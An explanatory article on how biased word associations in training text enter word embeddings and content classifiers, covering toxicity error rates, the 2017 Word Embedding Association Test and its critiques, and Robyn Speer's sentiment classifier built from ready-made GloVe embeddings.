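# How Biased Word Associations in Training Text Affect AI Content Classifiers

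## How a content classifier learns from text, and where bias can enter

A content classifier is a program that assigns a post a moderation label or score, such as "toxic" or "hateful". "Toxic" usually means rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Hate speech is narrower and attacks people for belonging to a group. Websites use classifiers because there are too many posts for people to check them all. In 2021, the Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, processed 500 million requests a day, according to *Lost in Moderation*, an audit of five commercial classifiers by Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025).

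Content classifiers learn from large amounts of human writing, in which some groups are mentioned near hostile words more often than others. Researchers have long worried that this pattern leads classifiers to make mistakes, such as removing a harmless post because it names a group or leaving abuse up because of the people it targets.

### From words to numbers

A classifier works by arithmetic, so to process a harmless post such as "My Muslim neighbour brought us dinner", it first replaces each word with a list of numbers, called a word embedding. The numbers depend on which other words tend to appear near that word. The oldest method counts how often each of those words appears close by. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2021), describes this method alongside word2vec, which trains a small program to predict whether one word is likely to appear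 near another and keeps the numbers the program learns. Both methods give similar lists to words that people use in similar ways.

A toy version shows how an association gets in. Suppose a collection of news stories, and count only two nearby words, "dinner" and "attack". In these invented counts "neighbour" appears 9 times near "dinner" and once near "attack", "gunman" once and 8 times, and "Muslim" 3 times and 4 times. Each word is now an arrow on graph paper: (9, 1), (1, 8) and (3, 4). Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. Multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two arrows:

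cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 for arrows with the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles, and −1 for arrows with opposite directions. For "Muslim" and "gunman" it is 35 / 40.3, or 0.87. For "Muslim" and "neighbour" it is 31 / 45.3, or 0.68.

So "Muslim" ends up closer to "gunman" than to "neighbour" because "Muslim" and "gunman" both often appear near "attack", even if they never appear in the same sentence. The counts also don't record who attacked whom, so a report of an attack on a mosque moves "Muslim" closer to "gunman", just as a report of an attack by a Muslim does.

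Real embeddings use hundreds of numbers per word. *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines*, a Princeton CITP blog post, describes words as points in a space of 300 dimensions. The post covers the research behind the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures whether one set of words lies nearer to pleasant words than another set does. One commenter objected that any prejudice in the space must come from whoever built it. Another replied that the bias comes from the text, because the algorithm only places words with similar contexts near each other, which leaves the researchers little room to add their own opinions.

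This kind of embedding is static, so each word has the same list of numbers wherever it appears. "Muslim" gets the same numbers in the dinner post as in a death threat. Transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, also start with a fixed list for each word, but they adjust it in layer after layer using the surrounding words. The explainer *Words as Numbers* gives the example of "bank", which ends up with different lists in sentences about depositing money and about a river. In principle, "neighbour" and "dinner" could likewise move the numbers for "Muslim" further from those for "attack", though experiments are needed to show whether they move them far enough.

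### From numbers to a decision

A very simple classifier averages the lists of numbers that represent the words in a post, multiplies each number in the average by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. To set the weights, people first label example posts as toxic or acceptable. Training then adjusts the weights until the scores match those labels as closely as possible.

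Embeddings are useful here because labelled examples are scarce. Without them, a classifier relies on seeing the same words it saw in training. With them, a classifier that has learned to score "gunman" high will also score "shooter" high, because the two words have similar embeddings. For the same reason, "Muslim" might also get a higher score, even if no labeller ever marked a post containing it as toxic. The bias transfer hypothesis is that embedding bias (a difference between groups in the embeddings or the pretrained model) carries over into classifier bias (a difference between groups in the finished classifier's errors).

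Transformers usually learn in two stages. They are first pretrained on large amounts of general text without moderation labels, then fine-tuned on labelled examples of one task, such as spotting hate speech. Fine-tuning can change the model's internal representations as well as the final scoring step, so an association learned in pretraining may fade or survive. With a large language model, a platform can skip task-specific fine-tuning and instead write its rules into the instructions and ask the model to apply them. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) discuss this approach as "policy-as-prompt" in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*.

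Suppose the classifier gives the dinner post a score of 0.62. The score has no effect until somebody chooses a threshold. A small site might delete every post above 0.6, including this one. Another site might delete only posts above 0.8 and send those between 0.5 and 0.8 to a moderator, who would probably see at once that this one is harmless and keep it. Hartmann and colleagues describe both arrangements and note that Jigsaw advises against leaving the decision entirely to the software. The largest platforms use separate systems to score posts and to act on them. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech. Other software then deletes the post, demotes it or passes it to a review team, whose decisions become new training material.

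### The models that moderate in 2026

Neumann and colleagues wrote in mid-2026 that machine learning classifiers are the first line of moderation on almost all major platforms, while people mostly handle edge cases and appeals or label training data. Large language models, they wrote, were not yet widely deployed on their own. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bluesky, a smaller network, splits the work by subject. Hive's software applies labels such as those for pornography, gore and self-harm, and human moderators apply those for rudeness, intolerance and threats.

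Meta is changing faster than that general picture suggests. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would move content enforcement on its apps to "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years, and Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the tools being tested were built on large language models. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* relays a Financial Times report that these tools had already replaced half of all human review requests. Other companies are moving the same way, according to *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) by the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. A post in late 2026 may therefore be checked by a small fine-tuned classifier, a large language model with a rulebook in its instructions,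 or one after the other.

### Two error rates and two kinds of bias

All of these systems make two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that a classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of abusive posts that it misses. The counts below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable posts written by members | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 50 | 150 |
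| **False positive rate** | 5% | 15% |
| Abusive posts aimed at members | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, missed | 20 | 60 |
| **False negative rate** | 10% | 30% |

The top half of the table groups posts by author and shows author bias, with acceptable posts by members of group B flagged three times as often as those by members of group A. The bottom half groups posts by target and shows target bias, with the classifier missing abuse aimed at group B three times as often as abuse aimed at group A. Members of group B are therefore less able to speak and less protected from abuse. Moving the threshold cannot fix both problems at once, because a lower threshold would catch more of the abuse but also flag more of the group's own posts. The classifier's overall accuracy on these 2,400 posts is 88 percent, which does not reveal either bias.

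The dinner post names Muslims, but its author may well not be Muslim. Many studies count false positives on posts that *mention* a group, often because the data do not record who wrote them. These counts are evidence of bias against authors from that group only to the extent that people write about their own group more than others do, which seems likely but is an assumption.

Because most posts are harmless, even a small false positive rate can produce many wrong flags. When Majumdar and colleagues checked 1,000 random Bluesky posts by hand, they judged 2.7 percent unsafe. On a sample like that, a classifier with a false positive rate of 5 percent would wrongly flag about 49 posts, more than the 27 that were unsafe.

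Target bias appears in both old and new systems. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports an average false negative ratio of 0.12 across the names of social groups, but 0.49 for posts that mentioned "homosexual" and zero for those that mentioned "Latino". Those posts differed in more than the group they named, so some of the gap may reflect harder examples. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) avoided this problem by testing four large language models on sentences that were identical except for which of seven groups they named. Every model scored above 95 percent on balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on hateful and acceptable posts. However, two of them missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

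### Four places where bias can enter

Bias can first enter through the pretraining text. Elsafoury (2023), in *Thesis Distillation*, used normalised cosine similarity to measure how close neutral words for different groups lie to swear words in 15 sets of static embeddings. In embeddings made from posts on the forums 4chan and 8chan, words for women lay closest to the swear words, at 0.88, against 0.62 for LGBTQ people and 0.33 for non-white groups. In word2vec embeddings made from Google News, words for women lay furthest away of the three, at 0.29, so the group closest to the swear words differed between the two sources. These scores measure only bias in the embeddings, not classifier errors.

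Bias can also come from the choice of labelled examples. A common way to choose posts for labelling is to search for keywords. If the search returns plenty of abuse that mentions a group and few ordinary posts about its members, the group's name becomes a good predictor of the label "toxic", whatever the embeddings were like. If there are too few examples of abuse against a group, the classifier can instead miss that abuse. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors*, found accuracy 37 percent lower on posts targeting Black women, a group with few labelled examples in their dataset. Accuracy was 12 percent lower on posts targeting immigrants, which they attributed to the distinct style of hate speech against that group.

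Bias can also enter through the labellers' judgements. Two careful people can disagree about whether a joke is abusive, and the classifier learns whichever answer ends up in the data. Disagreements that cancel out do limited damage, but a bias that labellers share is worse. For example, they may read rudeness into a dialect such as African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. Systems that learn from moderators' past decisions, as Meta's do, run the same risk for as long as they are in use.

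Finally, bias can enter through the rules and the threshold. Rules shape the labels because labellers follow written guidelines, and large language models now also receive the rules directly in their instructions. When Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic but left out immigrants, the gap for women remained, and one model began to miss hate against immigrants.

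A badly chosen threshold can cause many errors even when a classifier's scores are fairly good. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of veiled hate speech, Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2 percent of acceptable posts but missed 75.4 percent of hateful ones. Given one hateful and one acceptable post, however, it would score the hateful one higher about 83 percent of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful posts. On a set of long reader comments, Google's Natural Language API wrongly flagged 58.4 percent of the acceptable ones. It ranked such pairs correctly only 67 percent of the time, so no threshold would have separated hateful comments from acceptable ones well.

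In a finished system, these sources of bias are hard to tell apart. In their survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) point out that a classifier's overreaction to particular words can come from how its makers collected the examples, from the labelling, or from both. Pretraining is a third possible source. If the dinner post is removed at a score of 0.62, the score alone cannot show which source was responsible. The remedy depends on the source, since cleaner pretraining text will not correct careless labels.

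Do a classifier's unfair errors come from the associations a model picks up from general text, or mainly from the labelled examples, the labellers and the rules?

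## The 2017 word association test on word embeddings

Associations in general text can cause a classifier's unfair errors only if they first get into the embeddings. The best-known evidence that they do is from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They ran ten comparisons on embeddings that other researchers had already trained on web text. Eight copied psychology experiments on people, and all ten results matched predictions from the human studies. Their method, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), became the most common test of embedding bias.

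### The human test that WEAT copies

The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998, measures how quickly people sort words. In one round, a participant presses the left key for flowers and pleasant words and the right key for insects and unpleasant words. In another round, flowers share a key with unpleasant words, and insects with pleasant words. Most people are faster in the first round, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how strongly a person associates flowers with pleasantness. The same procedure measures racial bias when first names replace the flowers and insects.

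Psychologists report the result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the average reaction times in the two kinds of round (on a logarithmic scale), divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the times vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The original flower and insect test had 32 participants and a d of 1.35.

Caliskan and colleagues used cosine similarity in place of the IAT's reaction times, which embeddings don't have. If "rose" is closer to "love" than to "filth", they treat this as equivalent to a person pairing "rose" with "love" faster than with "filth".

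### How WEAT works, step by step

WEAT uses four lists of words. Two contain target words, such as flowers (X) and insects (Y). The other two contain attribute words, such as pleasant words (A: "caress", "freedom", "health") and unpleasant words (B: "abuse", "crash", "filth"). The test uses lists because most words have several meanings, which makes comparisons between two single words noisy.

Each target word w first gets an association score, which is its average similarity to the pleasant words minus its average similarity to the unpleasant ones:

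s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive score means that the word lies closer to the pleasant list. Here are four invented examples:

| Word | Mean similarity to pleasant words | Mean similarity to unpleasant words | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| daisy | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| bee | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| wasp | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.02 |

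The effect size compares the two target lists:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

The flowers average 0.08 and the insects average 0, a difference of 0.08. Dividing that by the sample standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.052, gives a d of about 1.55. That counts as a very large effect, although the underlying similarities differ by only a few hundredths.

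Dividing all four scores by ten would leave d at 1.55, because the gap and the spread would shrink together. Adding 0.3 to every score would also leave d unchanged, even though all four words would then score as clearly pleasant. So d measures the gap between the two lists relative to the spread of the scores. A large d for two sets of names does not show that either set is closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones, or that the gap is wide enough to affect a program that uses the embeddings.

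WEAT's d also has a ceiling of 2. If all flowers had one score and all insects another, the standard deviation would be exactly half the gap between the two scores, and d would be 2. The sample standard deviation, used in the example, lowers the ceiling a little, to 1.73 for four words and 1.98 for fifty. The conventional labels "small" and "large" transfer poorly to WEAT because they come from the ordinary Cohen's d, which divides by the spread within each group and has no such ceiling.

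The last step is a permutation test, which checks whether the separation could be due to chance. It pools the target words, splits them into two equal lists in every possible way, and calculates how often a split produces a bigger gap than the real one. (The 2017 paper's text describes shuffling the attribute words, but its formula re-splits the target words.) The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y, or 0.16 in the example. Four words allow only six splits, and none of the others exceeds 0.16. But a random split has a one in six chance of matching the real one, so the example is weak evidence despite its large d. Eight words in each list allow 12,870 splits, and 25 allow about 126 trillion, so the published tests could reach very small p-values.

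### What the ten comparisons found

The main embeddings came from GloVe, a method that uses counts of how often words appear near each other, here within a ten-word window. GloVe's developers had trained them on 840 billion words of web text. Caliskan and colleagues used a ready-made set because it left them fewer choices and because real applications used the same files. They then repeated every test on word2vec embeddings trained on about 100 billion words of Google News. The table gives d for each.

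| Association tested | People (IAT) | GloVe, web text | word2vec, Google News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| The same, with names from a résumé experiment | none | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| The same résumé names, with shorter attribute lists | none | 1.28 | 0.72 |
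| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Maths with male words, arts with female words | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science with male words, arts with female words | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental illness temporary, physical illness permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young people's names pleasant, old people's names unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

The flowers and weapons were a check on the method, because those associations are uncontroversial. The names test used 32 European American names, with "Brad" and "Emily" on some of the lists, and 32 African American names, such as "Jamel" and "Lakisha". Several African American names in the original IAT were too rare in the web text to have usable embeddings, so the researchers dropped them and removed the same number of European American names at random.

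The human and embedding figures in each row are not directly comparable, because the human figures summarise variation among people or trials and the embedding figures summarise variation among words. The table therefore doesn't show that web text is more sexist about careers than people are. "Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases" warns against this comparison.

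The two columns for embeddings can be compared more safely, and they differ most for names. The racial effect for the IAT names fell from 1.41 in web text to 0.58 in Google News, and the effect for young and old names disappeared. Caliskan and colleagues attribute this to noisy counts for uncommon names in the smaller Google News collection. A real difference between news and the wider web could also contribute. In their 2016 draft, they wrote that every word2vec test was statistically significant, but they corrected this in the published version and reported the one exception.

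The résumé names come from a field experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. They sent nearly 5,000 résumés to 1,300 job advertisements, changing only the applicant's name, and found that European American names were 50 percent more likely to bring an interview. The embeddings placed the European American names closer to pleasant words than the African American names. Caliskan and colleagues count this as further evidence that implicit bias helps explain the employers' behaviour. The result shows that ordinary writing contains an association that could account for the gap in interviews, but not that the employers learned it from writing.

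A second method, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), checks embeddings against facts. It scores each word separately and then tests whether the scores track a real-world quantity:

s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B together

The researchers computed this score for 50 occupations, with female words such as "woman" and "sister" as A and male words as B. They compared the scores with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015 US Bureau of Labor Statistics data. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For 50 first names that both men and women have, the correlation between the scores and the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 US census was 0.84.

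The word "bias" is hard to apply to this result because an embedding stores facts and prejudices in the same way. "Nurse", for example, lies close to "woman" partly because most nurses are women. Narayanan wrote in the Princeton CITP post that algorithms have no good way to tell such facts from prejudices. A reader commented on the post that an angry article against associating men with programming would probably strengthen the association, since it would mention both.

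### What the authors concluded

Caliskan and colleagues use "bias" neutrally, to mean any prior information that guides a decision. They call a bias "stereotyped" when it comes from parts of culture known to lead to harm, and they call actions based on it "prejudiced". They claim that a system that learns enough from text to understand language will also pick up stereotyped biases. Their only example from a working product is machine translation. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", and Google Translate turned two Turkish sentences with that pronoun into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." In the draft, they reported that the gender association of 50 occupation words almost perfectly predicted which pronoun would appear.

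Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan did not test a moderation system. Their 2016 draft came closest, with a thought experiment about a crude program that scores film reviews by how close their words are to positive and negative words. Because the embeddings associated European American names more strongly with pleasant words, replacing one with an African American name would lower a review's score. The published version omits this example. It also has no tests of identity terms such as "Muslim" or "gay", and its list of unpleasant words includes "sickness" and "tragedy" but no slurs or insults. Applying its results to toxicity scores therefore requires several further assumptions, which later experiments have had to test by checking whether scores on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) predict classifier errors.

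Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan doubted that removing bias from the embeddings was the right remedy, and their draft was openly sceptical of a method Bolukbasi and colleagues had just published for doing this. They argued that removing an association also removes information, and that people's ideas of prejudice change over time. They preferred to leave the embeddings alone and control how a system acts on them. Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* quotes Narayanan recommending an explicit way of deciding what is acceptable, rather than trying to "sanitize" the language. A moderation rule that forbids penalising a post for naming a group would fit that advice.

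More speculatively, they suggest that language by itself might pass prejudice from one generation to the next, since the embeddings come from text alone, with no experience of flowers or people. They propose this as a null hypothesis, an explanation to rule out before turning to more complicated ones. In the draft, they add that they do not necessarily expect it to be true in most cases.

The draft went further and claimed that "bias is meaning". Commenting on the Princeton CITP post, the computer scientist Hal Daumé III objected that "male" may be correlated with "doctor" but is not part of the word's meaning. Bryson replied that a word's meaning is the set of expectations people have about its use, but conceded that saying all bias is meaning might go too far. The published paper omits the phrase. Its title also changed, from the draft's claim that semantics learned from text "necessarily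 contain human biases" to the weaker claim that they contain "human-like" ones.

### Does the result depend on the word lists?

A researcher running WEAT must choose words to represent "women" or "unpleasant", and the result can depend on that choice. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, often without checking whether the words suited the new text.

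In one experiment, they imagined a scholar who wanted to know whether book reviews in some genres portray women more negatively than in others. They took six published lists of female words and measured how close each was to the average of a set of unpleasant words. The results were similar across lists in embeddings made from reviews of romance novels, but varied widely in those made from reviews of history and biography, so the scholar's conclusion about the two genres would have depended on the list. Some of this variation is unsurprising because the lists contained very different words. One began "sister, female, woman" and another "baker, counselor, nanny". The collections of reviews were also tiny compared with the 840 billion words used to train GloVe, but the large Google News embeddings showed similar variation.

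The permutation test only reshuffles the names already on the lists, so it doesn't show whether other names would have given the same result. The p-value of 10⁻⁸ for the racial comparison means that a random split of these particular names would be very unlikely to separate them this strongly.

Some attribute words also have associations other than pleasantness or unpleasantness. Antoniak and Mimno give the example of "cancer", a word on the unpleasant list that may appear more often near one demographic group than another in some texts. "Jail" and "poverty" are on the same list. An article condemning racial inequality in prisons would move African American names closer to "jail", and WEAT would score this as unpleasantness.

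Caliskan and colleagues had a partial defence, because they took their lists from existing psychology studies and so could not have picked words to get the result they wanted. Antoniak and Mimno answer that researchers should still check the lists they borrow. A better defence is that the racial effect does not depend on the most questionable words. In the original results, it persisted with the shorter attribute lists, which contain general words such as "awful", "nasty" and "failure" and do not mention jail, poverty or disease. The choice of words clearly changes the size of the effect, though. With the shorter lists, the effect for the résumé names fell from 1.50 to 1.28 in web text and from 1.24 to 0.72 in Google News.

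Longer word lists also reduce the influence of single words. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) uses the original target words but much larger sets of attribute words from LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into psychological categories. It reports no clear difference in positive or negative sentiment between male and female names, so an association test with long lists does not always find a bias.

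### Does it depend on how common the words are?

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) found a more technical problem. In GloVe and word2vec, the length of a word's arrow depends on how common the word is, and cosine similarity divides by that length. Suppose "door" appears equally often with "man" and "woman", after allowing for how common those two words are, so the top half of the cosine formula is 6 for both. If the arrow for "door" has length 2 and the arrows for "man" and "woman" have lengths 5 and 6, the cosines are 6/10 = 0.6 and 6/12 = 0.5. WEAT would record a male association for "door" that comes entirely from word frequency.

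For gender the problem is usually small, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge, because "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl" are about equally common in most text. The lists of pleasant and unpleasant words used for the racial results have no such natural pairs. Part of the error cancels when WEAT subtracts one target list from the other, but all of it cancels only if both lists have the same average tendency to appear with the attribute words. The proof shows that WEAT can report bias where there is none, but not how much of the 1.41 for African American names is due to frequency.

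Their other criticism is that WEAT is misleading when the lists are very short. If each target list has one word, d is always 2 or −2, however small the difference. Using one-word lists, they showed that WEAT can find "door" significantly more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", and significantly more female when they are "woman" and "man". Two target words can be split in only two ways, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5, and a p-value of 0 is not evidence of an association. Every list in the 2017 tests had at least six words, so this criticism is a weak reason to reject the original findings, though it is a good reason to distrust WEAT results from very short lists.

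Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA) to replace WEAT. RIPA measures how far a word's vector extends along the direction from words like "woman" to words like "man", without dividing by the vector's length. It also lets researchers compare the bias in embeddings with the bias in their training text, which helps show where the bias originates. In word2vec embeddings of Wikipedia, 200 randomly chosen neutral words were no more gendered than in the text, with an average of 0.119 against 0.125 in the text. But for 68 words from stereotyped analogies, the average rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the embeddings. "Nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative values mean female.

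So the algorithm adds to the stereotypes it finds, through the same shared-neighbour effect that put "Muslim" close to "gunman" in the earlier toy example. Caliskan and colleagues had noticed a related effect in pilot studies, where raw word counts gave much weaker results than embeddings.

### What does the human test measure?

Some of WEAT's authority comes from the IAT, and psychologists disagree about what an IAT score means. Morehouse and Banaji (2024), in *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, defend the view that it captures attitudes and stereotypes that operate without full awareness or control. Another interpretation is that people respond quickly to pairings they know from their culture, whether or not they agree with them. Psychologists also disagree about whether the scores predict behaviour. The 2016 draft cites a laboratory study in which people's implicit bias did not predict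 how cooperatively they treated others.

These doubts affect some of the 2017 claims more than others. If the IAT mostly picks up cultural knowledge, its results should match patterns in text, because much of that knowledge is written down. The finding that web text associates African American names with unpleasant words would hold even if the IAT were invalid, since it depends only on word counts. The argument about culture would be weaker, because it assumes that the human scores reflect something that makes people act unfairly. The doubts also matter in psychology, where Bhatia and Walasek (2023) describe WEAT as the dominant way to predict people's implicit attitudes from language. The usefulness of those predictions depends on how useful it is to know the attitudes.

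### From fixed embeddings to language models

WEAT was designed for static embeddings. In transformers, a word's vector depends on the sentence, so researchers adapting the test had to decide which vectors to use. One extension, SEAT, compares embeddings of whole sentences. Another, CEAT, collects a word's vectors from many sentences and treats the choice of sentence as a source of random variation. Other versions test images, speech and video.

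All of these rely on cosine similarity, which works badly in many transformers because nearly all the embeddings point in a similar direction. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) took 2,000 random embeddings from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.997, compared with 0.192 for a small version of GloVe. When almost every pair of words scores close to 1, the differences that WEAT measures are tiny, and the effect size d enlarges them because it divides by their spread. A few dominant directions that have little to do with meaning can then determine the result.

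Ono and colleagues ran the ten original tests on seven models, before and after correcting the geometry of the embeddings. The correction subtracts the average embedding from every word's embedding, then rescales the results so that they vary equally in all directions. Each embedding x becomes Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ), where μ is the average and Σ is the covariance matrix. More than 30 percent of the 70 results gained or lost significance after the correction, and the effects grew in some cases and shrank in others.

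The correction has some independent support, because the worst-affected models also became better at judging which words have similar meanings. This does not guarantee that the corrected bias scores are right, but it does mean that a WEAT result from an uncorrected transformer could be too high or too low. Ethayarajh and colleagues make a different criticism, that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

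Researchers still use the original test on new models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied it to two recent embedding models, from the Gemma and Qwen3 families. The targets were 20 job postings with "agentic" language, which stresses traits such as assertiveness, and 20 with "communal" language, which stresses care for others. The agentic postings were closer to male words, with d between 1.01 and 1.45. The paper also found biased behaviour in chat models given recruitment tasks. Because these were not the models it tested with WEAT, it treats the embedding scores as indirect evidence and makes no causal claim.

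Another approach uses a language model's word probabilities instead of geometry. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019), an early example, placed the WEAT words in template sentences. In *RPAM*, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) developed a version for models that generate text. They prompt the model with "These words are associated: man and", record how likely it is to continue with "math", "algebra", "poetry" or "art", and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The rest of the calculation follows WEAT. All ten associations from 2017 appeared in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B. An earlier measure based on cosine similarity had missed some of them in GPT-2.

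The score of ten out of ten is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Hodel and colleagues chose the wording of their prompts partly by checking which matched human associations on GPT-2. The scores also track what the models write, which is stronger evidence. When the instruction-following Mistral rated the pleasantness of 399 words, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the scores computed from its probabilities. But most of those words had nothing to do with social groups, so the result does not show that the method can predict how a model will treat a post about Muslims or gay people.

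The LLM Word Association Test, created by Bai and colleagues, measures bias in current chatbots by prompting them directly. It gives the model a shuffled list of career and family words and tells it to assign each one to a male or a female category. The score is the share of career words assigned to men plus the share of family words assigned to women, minus 1. A model that put 90 percent of career words with men and 80 percent of family words with women would score 0.7, and one that assigned words at random would score about 0. Models that show little bias when asked about it directly still produced stereotyped pairings on this test. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models that answered immediately with models that first worked through the task in writing, and found that the extra reasoning reduced bias on some tests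 but not all.

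## A sentiment classifier built from ready-made word embeddings

The draft paper by Caliskan and colleagues described a crude hypothetical program that would mark down a film review for containing an African American name. In July 2017, Robyn Speer built a very similar program and published the code as a warning in ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*. Speer helps to develop ConceptNet, a database of how words relate to one another.

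The program is a sentiment classifier, which scores text as positive or negative. Speer had seen the problem before, when a similar program gave Mexican restaurants low scores that neither the reviews nor the star ratings explained.

### The recipe

Speer took the easiest common option at each step. The embeddings were a ready-made GloVe set built from web text, with 300 numbers for each of 1.9 million words. The labels came from a published list of positive and negative words by Minqing Hu and Bing Liu. Some of the list's labels are debatable ("humorous" is positive and "comical" is negative), but it contains no names of people or social groups.

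Speer then trained a logistic regression model, which is a simple weighted-sum classifier, on 90 percent of the listed words. With embedding x, weights w and a constant b, a word's score is the logarithm of the odds that the word is positive:

score = w · x + b = ln( P(positive) / P(negative) )

A score of 0 means even odds that a word is positive or negative. Speer held back 10 percent of the words for testing, and the model labeled 95 percent of them correctly. It scored "world-famous" 6.9, "fragile" −4.0 and the misspelling "disapointment" −8.7, though it had never seen a label for any of them.

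The program scores a sentence by averaging the scores of its words. Because the model is linear, averaging the embeddings first would give the same result. Ordinary opinions get sensible scores, such as 3.89 for "this example is pretty cool" and −1.18 for "meh, this example sucks". Speer then tried sentences that express no opinion about anyone.

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
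| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

The sentences about names differ in only one of their four words, and each sentence's score is the average of its word scores. The 2.70 gap between the first and last sentences therefore means that the scores for "Emily" and "Shaniqua" differ by four times as much, or 10.8, which is about the difference between "world-famous" and "fragile". In a 40-word post, the same swap would change the average by only 0.27, so the effect is largest in short messages.

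Speer's design follows a well-known 2015 paper on averaging word embeddings, which used the same word list. Even so, some readers told Speer that nobody builds classifiers this way, according to ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*.

### Why the labels cannot explain the gap

The low score for "Mexican" comes from the word embeddings, which were trained on web text. In most classifiers it could come from the labelled examples, but here nobody labelled "Mexican", "Shaniqua" or any sentence containing them. The model learned only which regions of the embedding space hold positive words and which hold negative ones, then scored every other word by its position.

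Speer's explanation for the restaurant result is a real case of the "Muslim" and "gunman" problem. Many web pages use "Mexican" near "illegal", mostly in writing about immigration, so a model that learns to score "illegal" low also scores "Mexican" lower. The model does this even though the negative label on "illegal" is reasonable and doesn't refer to Mexicans.

The word list can still affect the size of the gap. A list with more words from crime reporting, for example, would probably lower the scores of groups that often appear in crime news, but only because the embeddings already connected those groups with crime.

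Another possible cause is that the classifier has to label every name either positive or negative. Speer tested this by adding 800 neutral words to the training data and weighting the model heavily towards neutral answers. The results hardly changed.

### Three sets of embeddings compared

A few sentences could be unrepresentative, so Speer scored 153 first names from four groups. The white and Black names came from the 2017 association test, and Speer added Hispanic and Muslim names. Speer measured bias with the F-value, which divides the variation between the groups' average scores by the variation among names within each group. A higher F-value means that a name's group is a better predictor of its score.

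| Embeddings | Accuracy on held-out words | F-value of bias |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, web text | 95.02% | 13.04 |
| word2vec, Google News | 94.30% | 15.57 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 97.46% | 3.81 |

With GloVe, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in eight million tries if the groups did not differ. But group membership accounted for only 21 percent of the variation in scores. "Mohammed" (0.83) scored above "Hank" (0.39), and "Alya" (3.92) above "Megan" (2.16). The scores for "Emily" and "Shaniqua" therefore differ much more than those for most pairs of names.

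Embeddings trained on news text did no better than those trained on the wider web. This need not conflict with the 2017 test, which found a smaller racial effect for names in Google News, because that test compared two groups and Speer's F-value reflects any difference among four.

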